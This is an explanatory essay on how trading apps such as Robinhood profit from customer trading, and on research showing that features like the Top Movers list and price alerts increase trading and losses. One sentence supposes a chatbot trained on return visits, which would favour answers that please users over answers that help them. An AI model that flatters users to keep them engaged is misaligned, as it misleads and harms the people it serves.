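# What trading apps show about the harm done by AI optimized for engagement

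## How trading apps earn money from activity

A trading app lets individuals buy and sell shares, cryptocurrencies and other assets on their phones without an adviser. The best known is Robinhood, a brokerage based in California, which had 28.4 million customers with money in their accounts at the end of June 2026 (Robinhood, 2026). These apps earn more when customers trade more, and their designers can add notifications, lists and rewards that make trading more likely. Researchers can measure unusually well whether such features leave customers better or worse off, because brokerages record every trade and customers' gains and losses are in money. The apps are therefore a measurable example of what happens when a company tunes software, including AI, to keep people active.

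*Attention-Induced Trading and Returns* (Barber, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes how trading commissions fell. Decades ago, individuals traded by telephone during market hours and paid a high fee, or commission, on each trade. Online brokers cut those fees sharply in the 1990s. Robinhood then became the first brokerage to offer commission-free trading on a simple mobile app, and its large American rivals dropped their own commissions in late 2019. This benefits less wealthy households, because even small costs keep them out of the stock market. About half of Robinhood's users in 2020 were investing for the first time.

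### One order, from tap to revenue

A broker that charges no commission has to earn money in other ways. Suppose a customer taps to buy ten shares of a company trading at about $100. On the public exchanges, the highest price any buyer offers is $99.97 and the lowest any seller will accept is $100.03, a gap called the bid-ask spread. The broker sends the order to a market maker instead of to an exchange. A market maker is a firm that stands ready to buy and sell shares all day and earns its money from the spread. It sells the customer ten shares at $100.02, a cent less than the lowest price on the exchanges, and soon afterwards buys ten shares from someone else at $99.98. It has made 4 cents a share, or 40 cents across the two orders. Out of the 20 cents it made on the customer's order, it pays the broker, say, 13 cents for sending the order.

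That payment is called payment for order flow. The customer sees no fee but has paid 20 cents more than the midpoint of the two quoted prices.

The share prices in this example are invented, but the 13 cents is realistic. In the second quarter of 2026, Robinhood earned $129 million on $956 billion of share trading, or about 13 cents per $1,000 traded, assuming all of that revenue was payment for order flow. Market makers pay for small orders because they are fairly safe to trade against. A person buying ten shares seldom knows something about the company that the market has missed.

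Critics make two objections to payment for order flow. The first is that a broker might send orders to the market maker that pays it most instead of the one that would give the customer the best price, although American brokers have a legal duty to seek the best terms reasonably available. The second, which matters more here, is that the broker earns more when customers trade more, whether or not they have any reason to trade. *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (Feng, Li and Liu, 2025) cites Robinhood's game-like interface and its payment for order flow together as an example of behavioural manipulation and conflicted incentives.

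The incentive to increase trading volume is older than the apps. Feng and colleagues also describe "churning", in which a human adviser encourages excessive trading to meet sales targets. But when brokers charged a commission, customers could see the price of every trade, and a fixed fee of several dollars made a $50 order hard to justify. Most customers can't see a cost inside the spread, and it is smaller for smaller orders, so nothing on the screen discourages small, frequent trades.

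### Where the revenue comes from

Robinhood's accounts show how much of its income depends on trading. EconoTimes' *Robinhood Sets Revenue Record as Third-Quarter Profit Falls 14%* (2026) gives the newest figures, for July to September 2026, and the company's release for the previous quarter separates interest from other income. An option is a right to buy or sell an asset at a fixed price before a set date. An event contract is a bet on whether something will happen, such as an election result.

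| Source of revenue | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Options | $342m (26%) | $399m (28%) |
| Event contracts | $156m (12%) | $173m (12%) |
| Shares | $129m (10%) | $121m (8%) |
| Cryptocurrencies | $100m (8%) | $120m (8%) |
| Remaining transaction revenue | $49m (4%) | $54m (4%) |
| Net interest | $389m (30%) | $557m (39%), interest and other together |
| Other, including subscriptions | $143m (11%) | |
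| Total | $1,308m | $1,424m |

Transactions brought in 59 percent of Robinhood's revenue in the second quarter and 61 percent in the third. The mix of transactions behind that revenue changes quickly. A year earlier, in the third quarter of 2025, cryptocurrencies supplied $268 million of about $1.27 billion in revenue, or 21 percent, according to Robinhood. Their share has since fallen to 8 percent, but growth in options and event contracts has more than made up for the loss.

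Dividing Robinhood's revenue by its trading volume shows that in the second quarter of 2026 it earned about 44 cents on every options contract, a little over one cent on every event contract, about $2.50 on every $1,000 of cryptocurrency, and 13 cents on every $1,000 of shares. A customer who spends $100 on a single options contract therefore brings in roughly thirty times as much as one who puts the same $100 into shares. This gives the company an incentive to encourage trading in particular products, as well as trading in general. Event contracts bring in little apiece, but customers traded 13.6 billion of them in the quarter. Fortune (2026) reported that Robinhood had previously shared that revenue with Kalshi, a prediction-market exchange, and other firms that ran the back end. In June 2026 Robinhood launched its own exchange, Rothera, in a joint venture with the trading firm Susquehanna.

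Robinhood earns some of its interest revenue without any trading, because it makes money on the cash customers deposit even if they never trade. Another part comes from lending to customers who want to trade with leverage, or borrowed money, which multiplies both gains and losses. Those loans more than doubled in a year to $21.6 billion. The 11 percent of revenue classed as "other" includes subscriptions and fees for servicing Trump Accounts, the federal investment accounts for children. Robinhood Gold, the paid membership, had 4.8 million subscribers, and its monthly fee rewards the company for keeping customers content whether or not they trade.

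Revenue averaged $187 a year per funded customer, about $111 of it from transactions. The transaction income does not depend on whether customers' trades make money. According to KSL's *Robinhood's quarterly profit falls as softer crypto activity outweighs robust trading*, tensions in the Middle East unsettled markets in the third quarter, and customers traded more as they adjusted their portfolios. Transaction revenue that quarter was 19 percent higher than a year earlier.

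### When engagement and welfare part

Engagement is how much people use a product, measured by visits, time spent, messages sent or, in a trading app, trades made. Retention is the share of users who come back after a given time. Engagement optimization means choosing a design or training a model to increase either one. Robinhood uses "engagement" in much the same way. It reported in its results that "active trader engagement reached new records" and cited trading volumes as evidence.

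The conflict of interest can be put in a few symbols. Compare an app with and without some feature, and write ΔE for the change in engagement that the feature causes, ΔR for the change in revenue and ΔW for the change in the user's welfare. For income from trading,

ΔR = r₁Δq₁ + r₂Δq₂ + … ,

where each q is the volume traded in one product and each r is what the company earns per unit of it. If the feature raises trading, ΔE and ΔR are both positive. The customer's profit or loss appears nowhere in the sum, so ΔW can have either sign. A plainer screen may help a nervous beginner to start saving, and then E and W rise together. A notification may prompt someone to buy a stock they would otherwise have ignored, at the cost of the spread and perhaps of a poor investment. The harmful cases are those in which ΔE > 0 and ΔW < 0.

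This can happen without anyone at the company intending harm. A design team that tests many versions of a screen and keeps whichever produces the most trading will keep both helpful and harmful versions, because the amount of trading doesn't distinguish between them.

Defenders of the apps can argue, with some justification, that a company looking beyond the next quarter has its own reasons to care about W, because customers who lose money leave. The argument is stronger for a firm that earns interest on balances and wants them to grow. But it holds only if customers notice the loss and connect it with the app. Someone whose account gained 8 percent in a year when the market gained 12 percent has done badly, but may not notice because the app still shows a profit.

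The same question arises for a chatbot whose makers score it on return visits, since its answers may bring people back by helping them or by pleasing them. A visit counts the same either way, so training that rewards visits will favour both kinds of answer.

A design is against user interests if it fails either of two tests, which rely on the user's own goals and judgment rather than an observer's tastes. A feature fails the first test if it leaves customers worse off by their own goals, such as when someone saving for a house ends up with less towards it than they would have had using the same app without the feature. It fails the second if customers would reject its influence once they saw plainly what it did. A customer who happened to profit from a stock that a notification pushed has no complaint under the first test, but might well object under the second to having been steered.

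The first test is much easier to apply, because trading records contain returns and costs. The second requires asking people, or showing them the effect and seeing whether they switch the feature off.

Users who knowingly pay for the fun of trading are a difficult case. Someone might set aside $500 a year for speculative options, expect to lose a good part of it, and enjoy the evenings spent trading. The account shows a loss, but entertainment was among the user's goals and they would endorse the arrangement on reflection, so the design passes both tests. However, their trading record may look exactly like that of someone who believes they are building a pension. The two differ in whether they know the likely cost, keep to a budget, and would still want the feature if shown what it costs them. A trading loss is therefore good evidence that W has fallen, but not a direct measure of how far.

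### The Massachusetts case

In December 2020, Massachusetts regulators filed a complaint against Robinhood that covered the design of its app. In passages quoted by Barber and colleagues, the state accused the company of "aggressive tactics to attract inexperienced investors". It also objected to the company's use of gamification "to encourage and entice continuous and repetitive use of its trading application". Gamification is the use of game elements, such as points, badges and leaderboards, outside games. At the time, the app gave new members a free share of stock after they scratched off an image resembling a lottery ticket.

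The state relied on its new rule that brokers who recommend investments have a fiduciary duty, meaning they must put the customer's interest first. Robinhood denied the allegations and said the rule did not apply to it because its customers direct their own trading and it makes no recommendations. In 2021 it sued to have the rule struck down. A lower court sided with the company in 2022, but the state's highest court reversed the decision in August 2023 and upheld the rule. In January 2024 Robinhood settled for $7.5 million, which also covered a separate matter over a data breach, and agreed to change its digital engagement practices, the design features that draw investors into using an app. The lawsuit was about the regulator's power to make the rule, and no court decided whether the features had made customers trade more, or lose more, than they otherwise would have.

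### Telling cause from correlation

In the first quarter of 2020, Robinhood's customers traded nine times as many shares as E-Trade's customers for each dollar in the average account, and forty times as many as Charles Schwab's. These ratios do not show that the app caused the trading, because an app with no commissions and a playful screen may attract people who would have traded heavily anyway (self-selection).

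Researchers have two main ways around this problem. In a randomized experiment, they give a feature to randomly chosen users. The groups then differ on average only in the feature, so any later gap in trading beyond chance must come from it. In a natural experiment, an outside event or an arbitrary rule changes conditions for some users or stocks for reasons unrelated to anyone's trading habits, and researchers compare these with similar users or stocks that were not affected.

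Outages at Robinhood are an example of the second method. Barber and colleagues found that when the app failed, trading by individuals across the market fell more in stocks that were attracting attention than in other stocks. This is strong evidence about what Robinhood's customers like to buy, but weaker evidence about the app's design, because an outage removes the customers from the market along with the app. An arbitrary size cutoff on one of Robinhood's stock lists isolates the design, because it varies one feature while the customers stay the same.

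## Lists of moving stocks and the herding that follows

In 2020, the Robinhood app had a "Top Movers" list of the twenty stocks whose prices had changed by the largest percentage since the previous day's close. It contained no advice, but it showed customers twenty companies out of the several thousand they could have bought, and people who pick their own stocks often buy what they happen to notice. When they do so without comparing the alternatives, it is called attention-induced trading. It affects buying more than selling because buyers can choose from the whole market, while sellers usually choose among the few stocks they already own.

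In a 2022 Journal of Finance study, Barber and colleagues give good evidence on whether the app changed what customers bought and on what happened to the stocks they crowded into. It is harder to establish how much of the crowding came from the list.

### Counting holders

Until August 2020, Robinhood published the number of its customers who held each stock, and a website called Robintrack copied the figures about once an hour. The record runs from 2 May 2018 to 13 August 2020. On the afternoon of 3 August 2020, 645,535 customers held Apple, while the median stock had 160 holders. Over the whole period the number of holdings rose from about 5 million to more than 42 million, and in May 2020 the average customer had about three.

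These are counts of people and don't show how much each one invested. A customer with one share counts the same as a customer with a thousand, and someone who doubles an existing holding doesn't change the count. A rise in the count means only that more customers bought into a stock than sold out of it.

To compare Robinhood's customers with other individual ("retail") investors, Barber and colleagues had to pick out retail trades from the public record of American share trading, which doesn't identify the traders. They used a method from *Tracking Retail Investor Activity* (Boehmer, Jones and colleagues, 2021), which works because market makers often fill small investors' orders at a fraction of a cent better than the quoted price. A trade at $10.008 probably came from a retail buyer, and one at $10.002 from a retail seller.

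On an average day, the top ten stocks accounted for 35 percent of net buying by Robinhood's customers, compared with 24 percent for retail investors in general. The top ten for net selling accounted for 25 percent at Robinhood and 14 percent in general. Buying was more concentrated than selling in both groups, as one would expect if attention influenced what people bought. But the gap between the two groups was about 11 points for selling as well as buying, and attention at the moment of purchase doesn't directly explain the gap in selling. Part of the reason may be that people who buy together also sell together. Roughly half of the sharpest one-day falls in the number of people holding a stock came within five days of a sharp rise.

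The 24 percent figure is less reliable than the 35 percent figure. Barber, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A (Sub)penny for Your Thoughts*, tested the method behind it by placing 85,000 retail trades between December 2021 and June 2022. The method identified only 35 percent of these as retail trades, and it misclassified purchases as sales, or the reverse, in 28 percent of those it identified. Such errors can make stocks with little net buying appear to have more, so they may have made other investors' purchases look more scattered than they were.

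### Gainers and losers on one list

Robinhood's customers might have concentrated their buying even without the app's influence, because many were beginners and many read the same online forums. To test for the app's influence, Barber and colleagues used an unusual feature of its Top Movers list, which ranked gainers and losers together by the size of the move. A stock that had fallen 30 percent appeared above one that had risen 25 percent. Most financial websites list the day's biggest gainers and losers separately, and tend to give the gainers the better position. Google users also search for the day's top gainers about twice as often as for the top losers. If the list influenced purchases, Robinhood's customers should have bought big losers about as eagerly as big gainers, while other investors favored the gainers.

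The researchers ranked stocks by how far their prices had moved overnight and then measured buying over the following day. Among retail investors in general, a falling stock ranked twentieth drew about 140 fewer net purchases than a rising stock of the same rank, and for stocks ranked first the difference was about 265. Among Robinhood's customers, the falling stock gained more new holders than the rising one, by about 50 at rank twenty and 115 at rank one. When the researchers ranked stocks by the whole day's price change instead, Robinhood's customers treated gainers and losers about equally, while other investors still preferred gainers.

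Barber and colleagues raise another possible explanation. Robinhood may have attracted more people who like to buy a stock after it has dropped, and they would have bought the losers with or without a list.

*Examining high-frequency patterns in Robinhood users' trading behavior* (Ardia, Aymard and Cenesizoglu, 2025) gives this explanation some support. It examines the same counts hour by hour for 2,583 companies. In the period right after an unusually large fall, a stock gained holders at a rate of about 21 a day, compared with 8 after an unusually large rise. Five periods later the rates were 13 and 12, which may be why studies using daily figures found little difference between falls and rises. The preference for fallen stocks was stronger for larger companies.

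Ardia and colleagues counted a move as extreme if it was in the top or bottom 5 percent of all moves, after allowing for each stock's usual volatility. That is about a hundred falling stocks at any one time, most of which can't have been on a list of twenty. Customers who bought falling stocks that weren't on the list would probably have bought some of the listed ones even without the list.

Barber and Odean showed in 2008 that American retail investors were already buying stocks after large moves in either direction in the 1990s, before the app existed. Michels (2024), in *Retail investor trade and the pricing of earnings*, found that the number of Robinhood customers holding a company's stock rose after both good and bad earnings results, with no sign that they were trading on better information. Robinhood's list, which mixed gainers and losers, may have strengthened this habit, but comparing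 its customers with other investors can't separate the list's effect from the customers' own tastes.

### The $300 million cutoff

The list also excluded any company whose shares were worth less than $300 million in total, which allows a much cleaner test. A company worth $305 million hardly differs from one worth $295 million, but only the larger one could appear on the list. If customers bought noticeably more of the stocks just above the cutoff, the list is the most likely reason, because bargain hunters have no reason to prefer those stocks to the ones just below it. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity.

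Barber and colleagues took companies worth between $300 million and $350 million that ranked among the twenty biggest overnight movers. They matched each one with a company worth between $250 million and $300 million whose price had moved by a similar amount. This gave them 1,332 observations, to which they fitted an equation of the form

new holders during the day = α + β × (1 if worth more than $300 million, otherwise 0) + f(company size).

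The function f is a smooth curve that accounts for larger companies generally attracting more buyers, and β is the sudden jump at the cutoff. With straight lines on either side of the cutoff, β was 96 extra holders, with a standard error of 39. More flexible curves gave 116 and 247. Widening the range of company sizes produced nine more estimates, from 49 to 175. All were positive, though some were only weakly significant and one was not significant.

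As a check, they repeated the exercise with a false cutoff at $250 million, where no company on either side could have made the list. They found no significant jump. The three estimates were 58, −11 and −111, so their sign depended on the choice of curve, whereas every estimate at the real cutoff was positive. But the check was imprecise and could have missed a modest jump.

The effect of appearing on the list may be larger than these estimates. The researchers didn't have copies of the lists, so they reconstructed them from overnight price changes, but the app updated its ranking throughout the day. Some stocks they treated as listed would have dropped off during the morning, which would shrink the measured jump.

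About a hundred extra buyers in a day is a lot for a small company, given that the median stock on Robinhood had only 160 holders. But the largest surges brought in more, averaging 1,100 new holders. The result also applies only to companies near the cutoff. A place on the list would probably make less difference to a company like Apple, which most customers already know about.

### When the app stopped working

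Robinhood's trading system failed three times in the first half of 2020: all day on 2 March, for nearly two hours on 3 March, and for about an hour and a half on 18 June. Customers of other brokers could still trade, so any drop in retail trading during these hours gives an idea of how Robinhood's customers would have traded.

Barber and colleagues measured retail trades as a share of all trades, with separate figures for the fifty stocks that Robinhood's customers held most widely and for fifty that were especially likely to attract attention. They chose the second group with a model that predicted surges in holders from recent price moves, trading volume, Google searches, news coverage and earlier changes in the number of holders. On 2 March the retail share fell by 6 percent of its usual level across all stocks, by 28 percent in the attention-grabbing stocks and by 36 percent in the most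 widely held. The table gives the change in percentage points for each outage.

| Outage in 2020 | All stocks | 50 most widely held on Robinhood | 50 attention-grabbing stocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March, all day | −0.7 | −5.2 | −4.9 |
| 3 March, late morning | −1.7 | −6.6 | −5.1 |
| 18 June, late morning | −0.7 | −3.0 | −0.8 |

During the June outage, retail trading in attention-grabbing stocks fell barely more than trading in other stocks, which fits the pattern poorly. The evidence that Robinhood's customers favored attention-grabbing stocks more than other investors did comes mainly from two consecutive days in March, when the pandemic was unsettling markets.

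The failures also don't seem to have come from a rush of trading, which would have made those days unusual anyway. Trading volume on 2 March ranked twelfth among the 21 days around it, and 18 June was the quietest of its 21. The errors in identifying retail trades matter less here as well. The test counts purchases and sales together, so confusing one with the other doesn't affect the result, and missed trades would distort it only if the method missed Robinhood's trades at a different rate from other brokers'.

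When service returned on 3 March, the retail share rose above its usual level for an hour, by 1.7 percentage points in the attention-grabbing stocks and 3.7 in the most widely held. Some customers had evidently postponed their trades rather than abandoned them. The outages also show that Robinhood had enough customers to matter in particular stocks, such as the fifty most widely held, where they made up about a third of retail trading.

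### What happened to the prices

Barber and colleagues define a herding episode as a day on which the number of customers holding a stock jumps sharply. Each day, they selected the 0.5 percent of stocks with the largest percentage increases in holders, counting only stocks that had started with at least 100 holders and gained more. They found 4,884 episodes, about nine a day. In the median episode, the number of holders rose by 56 percent.

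The stock's price usually jumped as well, by 14 percent on average. Most of that rise had already happened when the market opened, before most of the day's buyers could trade. In about a third of the episodes, though, the price had fallen steeply.

The researchers then tracked each stock's abnormal return, meaning its return minus that of the whole market, from the close on the day of the episode. The average stock lagged the market by 1.2 percent on the next day, 3.5 percent after five trading days and 4.7 percent after twenty. By then, about two-thirds of the stocks had done worse than the market. The researchers found little further abnormal return over the following two months.

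Stocks tended to do worse after larger jumps in their number of holders. Barber and colleagues found more than 20,000 episodes in which a stock's number of holders rose by at least 10 percent in a day, and the average abnormal return over the next twenty days was −1.8 percent. In the 45 episodes with a rise of at least 750 percent, the average was −19.6 percent. An average of 45 cases is imprecise, but the losses grew steadily between these two thresholds, and the pattern was the same when the researchers included only small companies.

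Company size matters a great deal. The next table shows average five-day abnormal returns for different groups of episodes. The overall figure is 2.9 percent instead of 3.5 because the table comes from regressions that compare each stock with others on the same day.

| Episodes included | Abnormal return over five trading days |
|---|---|
| All | −2.9% |
| Companies worth under $1 billion | −4.3% |
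| Companies worth over $1 billion | +0.1% (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Share price above $5 | −0.9% |
| Before 13 March 2020 | −2.2% |
| After 13 March 2020 | −4.6% |

Customers who crowded into large companies lost nothing by it on average. Most of the losses came from small companies, especially shares costing less than $5, which appeal to people with little money to invest.

Robinhood's customers as a group could still have come out ahead if enough of them had bought before the crowd arrived and sold to the latecomers. To check, the researchers compared customers' average buying and selling prices from ten days before each episode to twenty days after it, valuing unsold shares at the final price. Customers lost 4.3 percent per episode on average, or 5.5 percent relative to a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index.

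### Why a crowd loses money

The usual explanation is price pressure followed by reversal. Suppose good news raises a small company's shares from $10 to $11, which is what they are now worth. The jump puts the stock on an app's list of moving stocks, and a thousand users who see it each place a $200 order. The market makers filling those orders have few shares on hand, so they raise the price until other owners are willing to sell, and it reaches $12. No new information about the company caused the rise from $11 to $12. Once the orders stop, nobody will pay $12, and the price falls back to $11. A customer who bought at $12 has lost about 8 percent.

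The same $200,000 of orders would be a tiny share of a day's trading in Apple, which explains why large companies show no effect. The explanation also fits the worse results during the pandemic, when the crowds were bigger. The number of holders rose by 47 percent in the median episode before mid-March 2020 and by 83 percent in the median episode afterwards.

Professional traders can profit from such a rise by selling short, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back later at a lower price. Many seem to have done so. On the days of herding episodes, short selling in the affected stocks exceeded that in other stocks by about eight and a half times a stock's normal daily amount, after allowing for the day's return and news coverage. In principle, short selling should stop prices from overshooting, but shares in small companies can be expensive to borrow, and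 short sellers lose money if continued buying pushes the price higher. Binder, in a student thesis at the Erasmus School of Economics, analyzed the Robintrack counts separately and also found poor returns in the five days after the largest jumps, but only in stocks that are difficult to sell short.

Stocks that jump may tend to fall back whoever has been buying them, so Barber and colleagues tried to allow for this. Adjusting for each stock's recent returns reduced the five-day loss from 2.9 to 2.6 percent, and adding separate adjustments for the day's biggest risers and fallers reduced it to 2.2 percent.

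Better evidence comes from stocks that had already fallen overnight before the crowd bought them. These lost a further 1.5 to 2.3 percent over five days, when they should have risen if prices were merely bouncing back. Perhaps eager buyers had delayed the price's adjustment to bad news.

It is harder to say whether Robinhood's customers caused the price swings or merely took part in them. When the researchers looked for surges of buying among retail investors generally, 73 percent of the episodes they found matched those among Robinhood customers. Barber, Lin and Odean had already found poor returns after such surges between 2000 and 2019, starting long before Robinhood existed. Robinhood's customers lost money in either case, but much of the price movement may have come from investors who didn't use the app.

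The list did not necessarily cause the herding. A stock that ranked among the twenty biggest movers was about 5 percentage points more likely to have a herding episode the next day, when the usual chance was about 0.1 percent. That increase combines the effect of the list with the effects of everything else that follows a large price move, including news coverage and online discussion. The median company in these episodes was worth $375 million and a quarter were worth less than $45 million, so between a quarter and a half were below the $300 million cutoff and too small to appear among the Top Movers. The cutoff test measured buying, and doesn't show whether stocks just above the cutoff later did worse than those just below it.

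The losses appear when many people suddenly buy shares in the same small company, not when retail investors buy in the ordinary way. Boehmer and colleagues found that the stocks retail investors were buying on balance beat the stocks they were selling by about 0.1 percent over the following week.

### Welch's consensus portfolio

Welch (2022), in *The Wisdom of the Robinhood Crowd*, used the same holder counts and reached a much more favorable verdict on the app's customers. Welch imagined a single portfolio that represented all of them, in which each stock's weight was its share of all holdings:

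wᵢ = Nᵢ / (N₁ + N₂ + …),

where Nᵢ is the number of customers holding stock i. If twice as many people hold Ford as Apple, the portfolio has twice as much money in Ford, whatever the two share prices are.

In the 2020 working paper, Welch calculated that this portfolio earned 1.3 percent a month more than expected from its exposure to the market and to five other factors that economists use to explain stock returns. This excess return is called alpha.

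The customers' more unusual choices made little difference to the result, because most of the portfolio's weight was in large, heavily traded companies. In January 2019 a cannabis company, Aurora, was briefly the most widely held stock on Robinhood, with 244,532 holders to Apple's 237,521. Another cannabis company, India Globalization Capital, ranked 27th at the end of that year but made up only 0.6 percent of the portfolio.

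The customers also didn't panic when the market crashed. Between 19 February and 23 March 2020, the S&P 500 fell by a third while the number of holdings on Robinhood rose, so many customers held stocks when the market recovered. Welch attributed this more to luck than judgment, and rejected the idea that they were "cannon fodder" for professional traders.

Barber and colleagues ran a similar calculation and estimated the customers' overall alpha at 0.006 to 0.021 percent a day, compared with Welch's 0.065 percent. Their standard errors were about 0.03, so they could not distinguish the alpha from zero.

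The two portfolios differ in their details. Welch reset every holding to the same size at each step and included only ordinary company shares. Barber and colleagues assumed that each new holder invested an equal sum, then let that sum grow or shrink. The gain is not very robust if choices like these can reduce it from more than 1 percent a month to an amount too small to detect.

The result also depends on the period studied. In a student thesis, Viala disputes Welch's conclusion and attributes most of the good performance to the start of the pandemic. Estimates from Barber and colleagues are consistent with this. They are slightly negative before March 2020 and positive afterwards, although neither is distinguishable from zero.

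A few months could make a large difference to a stock's return, as with American Airlines. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Puncturing the Small-Investors-are-Bad-Investors Narrative*, the airline made up 2.3 percent of Welch's portfolio at the end of June 2020, compared with 0.02 percent of the American market. Its shares gained 18 percent that month but lost 55 percent over the first nine months of the year.

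### How both results can be true

Welch's result, even if accepted in full, is compatible with the losses after herding episodes, because Welch measured everything customers held and the herding results concern a small part of what they bought. Someone who put $100 into a surging biotech company last week and lost $5 could still be ahead of the market overall if they had made good gains on Apple and Ford shares owned since 2018.

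A rough calculation shows that such losses could easily go undetected in customers' total performance. The 4,884 episodes brought in about 1,100 new holders each, or 5.4 million new holdings. On an average day Robinhood's customers had 14.9 million holdings. If all holdings were the same size, a loss of 4.7 percent on the 5.4 million would have cost the combined portfolio about 1.7 percent over the whole period, or 0.003 percent a day. The standard error on the overall performance that Barber and colleagues measured was roughly ten times that daily figure, so their test could not have detected the losses from herding even if they had been several times as large.

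The assumption of equal size is a serious weakness that also affects Welch's portfolio. Welch tested how well holder counts stand in for money using a broker's records from the 1990s, which included the actual sums invested. The weights in a portfolio built from holder counts had a 97 percent correlation with those in a portfolio that counted every household equally. The correlation fell to 78 percent when households counted in proportion to their wealth. The consensus portfolio therefore reflects the typical customer's choices fairly well, but is less accurate about where most of the money went.

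Robinhood's welcome gift also adds some noise to the data. Each new customer received a free share, chosen at random, and many probably kept it. The data count anyone who did as a holder of a company they never chose, just like someone who invested their savings in it.

A high return on the whole portfolio also doesn't show whether the list served customers well, because the same people might have beaten the market by more without it. To find out, researchers would need the trades and balances of individual customers, some who had seen the list and some who hadn't.

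The public data can't show whether the pattern has lasted, because Robinhood stopped publishing its holder counts in August 2020. It said other people's reports of the counts "could be misconstrued or misunderstood". Studies by Michels and by Ardia and colleagues, from 2024 and 2025, still used counts from before that date. When the counts ended, Robinhood had about 13 million customers, less than half of today's number, and the counts didn't cover options or event contracts.

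## Notifications, points and badges

Push notifications are easier to study than lists because a broker may message one customer and not another who trades the same stock, which lets researchers compare the two. Points and badges are harder to study this way, since an app tends to show them to everyone, so researchers have built imitation trading apps and given the features to randomly chosen volunteers. These experiments give clearer evidence of cause, but their stakes are a few dollars at most, whereas data from real accounts show what people do with their own savings.

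### Messages and borrowed money

Arnold, Pelster and Subrahmanyam (2020), in *Attention Triggers and Investors' Risk-Taking*, used the records of a large broker that sells contracts for difference (CFDs). A CFD is a leveraged bet on a change in an asset's price, made without owning the asset. At five-to-one leverage, a $100 stake supports a $500 position, so a 4 percent move in the wrong direction costs $20, a fifth of the stake.

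The broker sent standard messages to customers' phones, each giving public information about one large company, such as a sharp price move. CFDs suit a study of risk because customers choose their leverage for each trade. A message about a volatile stock could make customers' holdings riskier just by drawing their attention to that stock. But if they also borrowed more than other customers trading the same stock at the same time, the message probably affected their borrowing too.

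The researchers counted a trade as a response if the customer made it within 24 hours of receiving a message about that stock. They then compared the change in recipients' leverage with the change among customers who traded the stock without getting a message. This method, called difference-in-differences, cancels out anything that affected both groups equally, such as the news behind a price move. Trades after a message carried leverage 19 percentage points higher, so a customer who would otherwise have taken a $500 position with $100 would take one of about $519.

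The extra risk on one trade is modest, about an eighth of the amount by which a customer's leverage typically varies. But the messages, which contained no fundamental news, also led customers to trade more and take larger positions. Half of the responses came within an hour and 21 minutes after the broker sent the message.

The broker didn't pick recipients at random, and may have picked customers who were about to take more risk anyway. To allow for this, Arnold and colleagues also used trades in stocks that the message didn't mention:

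effect = (recipients' change in the message stock − recipients' change in other stocks) − (non-recipients' change in the message stock − non-recipients' change in other stocks).

As an invented example, suppose recipients raise their leverage by 30 points in the message stock and by 8 in everything else, while non-recipients raise theirs by 5 and 2. The estimate is (30 − 8) − (5 − 2) = 19 points. Subtracting the 8 removes any general growth in the recipients' appetite for risk, and subtracting (5 − 2) removes the effect of anything that made the stock itself attractive to gamblers.

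The broker might still have foreseen that a particular customer would take more risk in a particular stock. So the researchers repeated the test with customers who hadn't looked the stock up on the broker's website, and again with customers who had never traded it. They also compared recipients' behavior with how the same customers had behaved after similar price moves before the broker began sending messages. The effect remained in all of these checks.

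### Robinhood's 5 percent alerts

Robinhood sends its price alerts by a fixed rule rather than hand-picking recipients. When a stock's price moves 5 percent within a day, the app notifies customers who own the stock or have it on a watchlist. The alerts are on by default.

Moss (2022), in *How Do Brokerages' Digital Engagement Practices Affect Retail Investor Information Processing*, compared retail trading in the fifteen minutes before and after a stock's price moved enough to trigger a Robinhood alert. Fast-moving prices attract traders even without alerts, so Moss used trading by non-retail investors as a benchmark for the effect of the price move itself. These investors see the same news but are unlikely to be reacting to Robinhood's alerts. Relative to that benchmark, retail trading rose by at least 25 percent. Checks using 4 percent moves, which trigger no alert, and Robinhood outages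 supported the conclusion that the alerts caused the increase.

The response was small in absolute terms. Moss estimates that about 1 percent of the Robinhood customers who owned a stock traded it in the hour after an alert. In the first fifteen minutes, retail investors made about eight extra trades after an alert about a price rise and six after one about a fall.

Sales made up 75 percent of the increase in trades after a price rise, and purchases made up 83 percent of it after a fall. Customers were evidently reacting to the price move described in the alert as well as noticing the stock. Attention alone should have had no particular effect on whether customers bought or sold, because people who already own a stock can as easily sell it as buy more. Moss identified retail trades with the method of Boehmer and colleagues, which sometimes mistakes purchases for sales. If those errors were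 random, the true imbalance was larger than the measured one.

Moss also tested whether the alerts made retail trades less well informed, by checking how well the balance of buying and selling predicted a stock's return over the next week. When a stock had risen, the balance predicted returns slightly better after the alert than before it. When a stock had fallen, there was no significant change. Moss concluded that the alerts and Robinhood's way of displaying information had no meaningful effect on how informed retail trading was overall. This result favors the app, but the test covers only the direction of trades by the whole group and leaves out what each extra trade cost the person who made it.

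The app's chart design also mattered. Robinhood plots a company's actual and expected earnings as dots, on a scale that depends on the highest and lowest values of the past four quarters, so the same gap can look wide for one company and narrow for another. Customers' trades after an alert followed the gap as it appeared on the screen, rather than the gap relative to the share price, the measure accounting researchers commonly use.

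### The same investor on a phone

*Smart(Phone) Investing?* (Kalda, Loos and colleagues, 2021) studied the effect of the phone itself, using the trades of more than 18,000 customers of two German banks who used the banks' mobile apps between 2010 and 2017. The data recorded whether each order came from a phone or another platform, such as a computer, so the researchers could compare phone trades with other trades by the same investor in the same month. Differences between people who like phones and people who don't can't affect this comparison, nor can a change in an investor's finances or mood that lasted the whole month.

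On their phones, investors were much more likely to buy lottery-type assets, which are cheap and volatile and occasionally produce a very large gain. The increase was 67 percent of their average rate of buying such assets. They were also 8.7 percentage points more likely to buy something from the top tenth of the past year's performers, and 6.6 points more likely to buy from the bottom tenth. Robinhood's customers similarly favored assets whose prices had moved sharply in either direction, but the bank customers were 45 years old on average and had nine years' experience with their banks.

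Once customers could trade on a phone app, they bought, if anything, more lottery-type assets on other platforms too. This suggests they weren't just using the phone for speculative trades they would otherwise have made at a desk. The researchers could test this because one of the banks released its app for iPhones and Android phones at different times.

Kalda and colleagues also looked for the cause. The banks' apps prominently displayed stocks with very large recent gains or losses, but the phone effect remained about as strong when the researchers excluded the day's winners and losers, or counted only mutual funds, which the apps didn't promote in this way. The effect was no stronger on iPhones than on iPads, so the small screen wasn't responsible either. It was stronger after the exchanges had closed, and controlling for the time of day reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Part of the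 effect therefore seems to come from being able to trade anywhere at any hour, which a regulator couldn't change by banning a list or a badge. The effect had not faded up to seven years after a customer first used the app.

### A simulated app with 9,140 users

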